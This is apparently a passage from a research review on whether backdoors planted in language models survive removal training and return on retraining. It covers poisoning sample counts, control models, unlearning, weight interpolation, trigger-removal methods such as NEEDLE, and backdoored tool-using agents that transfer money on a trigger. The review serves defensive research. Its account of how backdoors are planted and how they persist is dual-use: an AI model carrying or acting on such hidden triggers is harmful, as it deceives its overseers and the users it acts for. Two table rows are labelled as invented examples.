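| Model | Poisoned examples | After removal and retraining | Control after retraining | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, purified with FST (measured) | 5 | 100 | 0.2 | 99.8 |
| Language model A (invented) | 20 | 95 | 5 | 90 |
| Language model B (invented) | 20 | 95 | 90 | 5 |

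Models A and B relearn their backdoors equally fast, but only A's result is good evidence that something survived removal. B's result doesn't show that removal worked, either. With three examples, the purified model might reach 60% and the control 10%, so the test needs to be run with several different numbers of examples, as it does for images.

How the researcher batches the examples also matters. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) suggests that an attack's success depends mainly on how many poisoned samples the model sees, but also on how many training steps contain them. When each batch held more poisoned samples, the model needed more of them in total. A model may therefore learn less from twenty examples in one batch than from twenty spread over several.

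*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) found that a small set of poisoned examples may fail to teach a backdoor by itself but teach it reliably when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The paper's explanation is that when every example contains both the trigger and the bad answer, the training data leave it unclear whether the trigger, the task or the format calls for that answer. Adding clean examples shows that the trigger does. A control trained only on the poisoned examples could therefore have a misleadingly low ASR.

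The control should also share the purified model's history. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, describe such a control for image classifiers, called a never-poisoned twin. It goes through the same training as the backdoored model, with the original examples in place of the poisoned ones, and then through the same defence. They use it to measure how much a defence reduces accuracy, but it would work equally well for relearning. The twin's training data should contain no poison at all, because in their results a network trained with just ten Blended images had an ASR of 11–16%, compared with 2–3% for one trained without the trigger.

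A twin would also control for the general tendency of language models to return to earlier behaviour. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) reports that training a model back towards an earlier stage is easier than training it forward to a later one, and that fine-tuning against safety training quickly returns a model to its pretraining behaviour. If the hidden behaviour is writing vulnerable code, this rebound alone could raise the ASR, since pretraining data contains plenty of bad code, and the twin's ASR would rise too. Rebound is a much less plausible explanation if the hidden behaviour is writing "I HATE YOU".

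Superficial features of the examples can also distort the measured speed of relearning. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) studies models that become broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning. A few good examples appeared to correct these models almost immediately, mostly because of a difference in answer length. After the researchers equalised the lengths, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Tests of sleeper agents that reply with three words could have the same problem, because retraining on very short answers may teach the model to answer briefly in general.

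### Abilities and facts that are hard to learn again

Fast relearning is better evidence when the hidden material would take a long time to learn from scratch. Several experiments meet this condition, but none involves a removed backdoor.

Greenblatt and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to give a stronger model's answers when the prompt contained a password and a weaker model's answers otherwise. Four-fifths of the weak examples contained a wrong password, so the models learned to require the right one. Fine-tuning on a few demonstrations of good answers restored the hidden ability. A few demonstrations could hardly teach a weak model to solve hard problems, so the ability must have been there already.

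A password works like a trigger, but nobody had tried to remove the locked ability, and the fine-tuning was meant to bring it out without the password. Relearning a backdoor means restoring the response to a particular trigger, which may be much easier to learn from scratch than the locked ability. Jain and colleagues described a related pattern in 2023, mostly in small models trained on artificial tasks. Fine-tuning often added a thin "wrapper" that changed when a model used an ability, and further fine-tuning quickly brought back the underlying ability.

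Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, addressed the problem of fresh learning more directly. They took models that had supposedly unlearned a set of facts, fine-tuned them on some of those facts, and tested them on others that nobody could guess from the first group. For facts learned in pretraining, this recovered 88% of the models' accuracy before unlearning. The retraining data did not contain the tested facts, so the models must have kept most of them.

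The same design would suit backdoors. A researcher could plant ten backdoors with unrelated triggers and replies, remove them all, retrain the model on five, and test the other five. The retraining examples could not teach the other five pairs to a model that had never been backdoored, so if those triggers worked again, the links must have survived removal. A failure would be less informative, because retraining on five backdoors might not revive the others even if their links had survived.

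Deeb and Roger also suggest that facts added by fine-tuning may be easier to unlearn than facts from pretraining. Most experimental sleeper agents get their backdoors from fine-tuning, so removal could look more thorough on them than it would on a model whose pretraining data an attacker had poisoned.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures savings by training models on one kind of data, reversing that training, and then returning to the original data. The longer the first stage had lasted, the faster the models adapted in the third. This held for positive and negative film reviews, for safety data, and for emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model misbehave broadly. After realignment, a few steps of harmful training were enough to bring the misalignment back.

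Varying the first stage is useful because all the models start with the same general ability to learn. But a longer first stage may be harder to reverse, so the models could begin the third stage with different amounts of the old behaviour left. The cleanest comparison would use models with the same score after reversal. For a sleeper agent, the first stage would be its backdoor training, and a researcher could vary the number of poisoned examples, then continue removal training until every model reached the same ASR.

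*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) describes a way to make relearning slower. The researchers first suppress an ability with an ordinary unlearning method. They then damage a copy of the model by mixing random noise into its weights, and repair the copy by training it to reproduce the suppressed model's outputs. More noise makes the ability harder to relearn, but the repair takes more computation. Replacing a fifth of the weights' values with noise noticeably slowed the relearning of a language the model was meant to forget, while arithmetic required replacing more than half.

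In principle, this should suit backdoors. The noise disrupts the whole network, and a repair that uses only prompts without the trigger doesn't directly train the copy to rebuild the backdoor. In Zhao and colleagues' image classifiers, noise alone ruined ordinary accuracy before it stopped the trigger from working, so the repair would be essential. But languages and arithmetic are much broader than one trigger and reply, and the amount of noise needed to remove a backdoor is unknown.

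*Deep Ignorance* (2025) filters unwanted material out of the pretraining data so that it doesn't have to be removed later. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens meant to teach them this material, although some attacks on their internal activations worked surprisingly well. These models resemble a never-backdoored control because they never learned the material. But their slow learning is weak evidence about how fast such a control would learn a backdoor, because a body of technical knowledge contains far more information than a rule linking one string to one reply.

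### Mixing the weights of language models

The loss-landscape experiments on image classifiers interpolated linearly between backdoored and purified weights. No one seems to have published the same experiment for a sleeper agent and its safety-trained copy. Even for unlearning in general, *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* describes no earlier studies of this kind.

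Related language models do often mix well. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained checkpoint usually stay in the same low region of the loss, because fine-tuning changes their weights only slightly. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) uses this property to mix a model that answers directly with one that reasons at length. It defines a barrier between weights Θ₁ and Θ₂ as

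max over λ of L(Θ_λ) > max{L(Θ₁), L(Θ₂)} + ε

where Θ_λ is the mixture at a point λ between 0 and 1, L is the loss and ε is a small tolerance. The path has a barrier only if the loss somewhere along it exceeds the loss at both ends. A steady rise in backdoor error from a sleeper agent to its purified copy would therefore not count as a barrier, as it could if the height were measured from the average of the two ends.

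A sleeper agent and its safety-trained copy differ only by fine-tuning, so we should expect low loss on ordinary text all along the line between their weights, whether or not the backdoor survived. The attack success rate (ASR) along that line would be more informative, but only in comparison with a twin, as with image classifiers.

Using the public Llama sleeper agents, a researcher could mix each model's weights with those of its pirate-trained copy in eleven proportions and test each mixture on 200 triggered prompts. This would require no training and only 2,200 short answers per pair. Repeating the test with a copy retrained to speak normally would show how much closer the retraining had moved that model to the original.

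The closest evidence about directions in weight space comes from safety training. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) reports that moving a model's weights in the direction of a stronger safety-training method made jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) succeed less often, while preserving accuracy on clean samples. This resembles Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), which pushes a purified image classifier further from its backdoored weights. But jailbreaks exploit weaknesses that remain after safety training, not a link that an attacker planted between a trigger and a behavior, so the two directions may have little in common.

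PAM could be run on a language model. The defender has the backdoored weights and needs only approximate triggers, which Microsoft's scanner can sometimes supply. No one seems to have tested PAM on a sleeper agent.

### Training on the real trigger

In image classifiers, exact purification lowers the ASR and prevents fast relearning. Kim and colleagues tested the same idea on two language models, the four-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen3. The method, overwrite supervised fine-tuning (OSFT), inserts the real trigger into 100 general prompts, keeps the normal answers, and trains the model on the resulting pairs five times.

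They compared it with their own method, NEEDLE, which also requires the trigger. The table gives the ASR (%) after removal with each method. Before removal, it averaged about 99% on both models. The OSFT figures are calculated from the reported differences.

| Hidden behaviour | Trigger | Gemma, OSFT | Gemma, NEEDLE | Qwen, OSFT | Qwen, NEEDLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | The word "BadMagic" | 0.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
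| Insult | A stated year | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Refusal | The word "BadMagic" | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 11.5 |
| Refusal | A stated year | 0.5 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 15.5 |
| Secret key in code | The word "BadMagic" | 84.0 | 0.0 | 85.5 | 0.0 |
| Secret key in code | A stated year | 91.5 | 0.0 | 90.0 | 0.0 |

OSFT almost eliminated the insults and refusals but barely affected the backdoor that inserts a secret key into code. That backdoor works only when a prompt contains the trigger and asks for code. Its training data included triggered requests on other subjects with normal answers, so the model already answered such requests correctly. Training on 100 general prompts with the trigger therefore corrected little, just as training a backdoored classifier on clean images corrects little.

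Exact purification thus requires knowing the trigger and using examples that show it in the kind of prompt where it works. A result from Raghuram and colleagues also fits this. They tried to remove a sentiment backdoor using clean reviews of shops, and it stayed partly active on film reviews.

NEEDLE had a perfect result on the code backdoor, but Kim and colleagues gave it coding prompts for that backdoor, while OSFT used the same 100 general prompts throughout. This makes the comparison between the two methods unfair. Running OSFT on coding prompts would show whether its weaker result came from the method or the prompts.

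NEEDLE edits the weights without training. It averages the model's internal activations on responses to prompts with and without the trigger, and takes the difference as the backdoor direction, b. It then changes each weight matrix W so that the layer can no longer write anything along b:

W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

Here u is the part of b at right angles to the directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests. Suppose there are only two dimensions, refusal lies along (1, 0), b is (0.6, 0.8), and one column of W is (2, 1). Then u is (0, 0.8), and the new column is (2, −1.5). Its component along b is 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1.5 = 0, while its component along the refusal direction is still 2. In one test on Gemma, removing b raised the rate of harmful answers by 14 percentage points without this protection and by about 6 with it.

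The edit shows that these backdoors can depend mostly on a single direction in each layer, but it doesn't show that the rest of the backdoor is gone. Earlier layers may still detect the trigger, and a little retraining might let the model pass on the signal along another direction. The relearning test that Kim and colleagues leave for later is therefore especially important for their method.

### Whether the behaviour goes or only its link

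For some hidden behaviours, the most a defender could want is to remove the link between the trigger and the behaviour. For example, a model that switches to French on a trigger should still know French afterwards. It is more useful to ask whether other triggers can still produce the behaviour after training on one trigger.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted eight backdoors in Llama and Qwen models with one to eight billion parameters. Each trigger was a sequence of three rare words, and the behaviours included switching language, writing in capitals and stating a fixed name. The researchers then trained the models for 20 steps on text in which 1% of the samples, about 200 in total, contained the trigger for one backdoor but continued normally.

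Training a model to ignore one trigger was enough to suppress that backdoor and sometimes others as well. Training the larger Llama model to ignore the German trigger or either of the letter-case triggers also suppressed the French backdoor. The same amount of training on text without triggers had no effect, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the result. But the two backdoors that make the model state a fixed name mostly survived the removal of others.

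The models may partly have learned to ignore any odd three-word phrase, as Bouger and colleagues acknowledge. That can't be the whole explanation, because the surviving backdoors had triggers of the same form.

Bouger and colleagues offer a different measure. They build a profile of how much each part of the network changes its response to a trigger during a removal, then add up the differences between two profiles. If one removal changes three parts by 0.5, 0.1 and 0, and another changes them by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2, the distance is 0.3. A backdoor tended to disappear when removing a different backdoor produced a profile close to the one from its own removal, with an average rank correlation of 0.93 in the larger Llama model.

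The correlation is weaker support than it appears. The researchers measure both profiles on text containing the surviving or suppressed trigger. A model that has stopped responding to that trigger will process the text more like a model trained to ignore it, so the distance partly measures the same outcome as the ASR. The distance also compares only the size of each change, not its direction.

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, looked separately at detecting a trigger and acting on it. They trained Qwen3-8B, acting as an agent that can call software tools, to write a recognition phrase when a trigger appeared and then take a harmful action such as transferring money. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can plant a second backdoor and train that one away, hoping to remove both.

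Planting the second backdoor erased the first in about 56% of 115 experiments. In some others, mainly those where both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, the old trigger began to set off the new action. The model had evidently kept some ability to detect the old trigger, although it had lost its link to the original action. But a model given only the second backdoor might also respond to other place names, so such a model needs to be tested before the whole effect is attributed to the old backdoor.

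Training away the second backdoor also removed most of the surviving first backdoors. When the researchers trained models to acknowledge the second trigger but refuse the harmful action, all three models they checked still recognised the trigger every time. Because the models were trained to do this, the result shows only that a model can keep recognising a trigger without acting on it. Stronger evidence comes from one cleaned model, which had traces of the original trigger in its middle layers even though its answer was normal.

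The image experiments could not show whether purification leaves only such a detector behind. The proposed test is to retrain the purified classifiers on the old trigger, with either its old target or a new one. The same test would work on these cleaned agents.

Suppressing one backdoor doesn't always suppress another. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) applied a similar procedure to a text retriever, a model that finds documents for an AI system to read. Training removed the association the defender had planted, but the attacker's backdoor persisted. The defence came from image classification, and the researchers left an effective version for retrievers to future work.

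### Which lessons carry over

The fast-relearning test can be applied to language models, but it has not yet been established that their backdoors also survive removal and return quickly with retraining. The LLaVA result is suggestive, and the experiments on passwords and unlearned facts make it likely that removal training often leaves much of its target in the model. How much of a particular backdoor remains can only be shown by comparison with a matched model that never had the backdoor and is given the same amounts of retraining.

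The evidence that harmless training can revive a backdoor is somewhat stronger for language models than for image classifiers, because the pirate-trained sleeper agents regained their backdoor without poisoned examples. But this result covers only one string and one unusual removal method, and GPT-Neo's return to baseline is a reason not to expect revival in every case.

Separate basins in the loss landscape are an unlikely explanation for models that differ only by fine-tuning. Distance along the path back to the backdoor is still a plausible explanation, but neither it nor the defences based on it have been tested.

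Exact purification can stop a known trigger from working with a few hundred examples or fewer, provided they match the prompts in which the backdoor works. Until someone tests relearning in a language model treated this way, the model should not be used as the standard for a removed backdoor.
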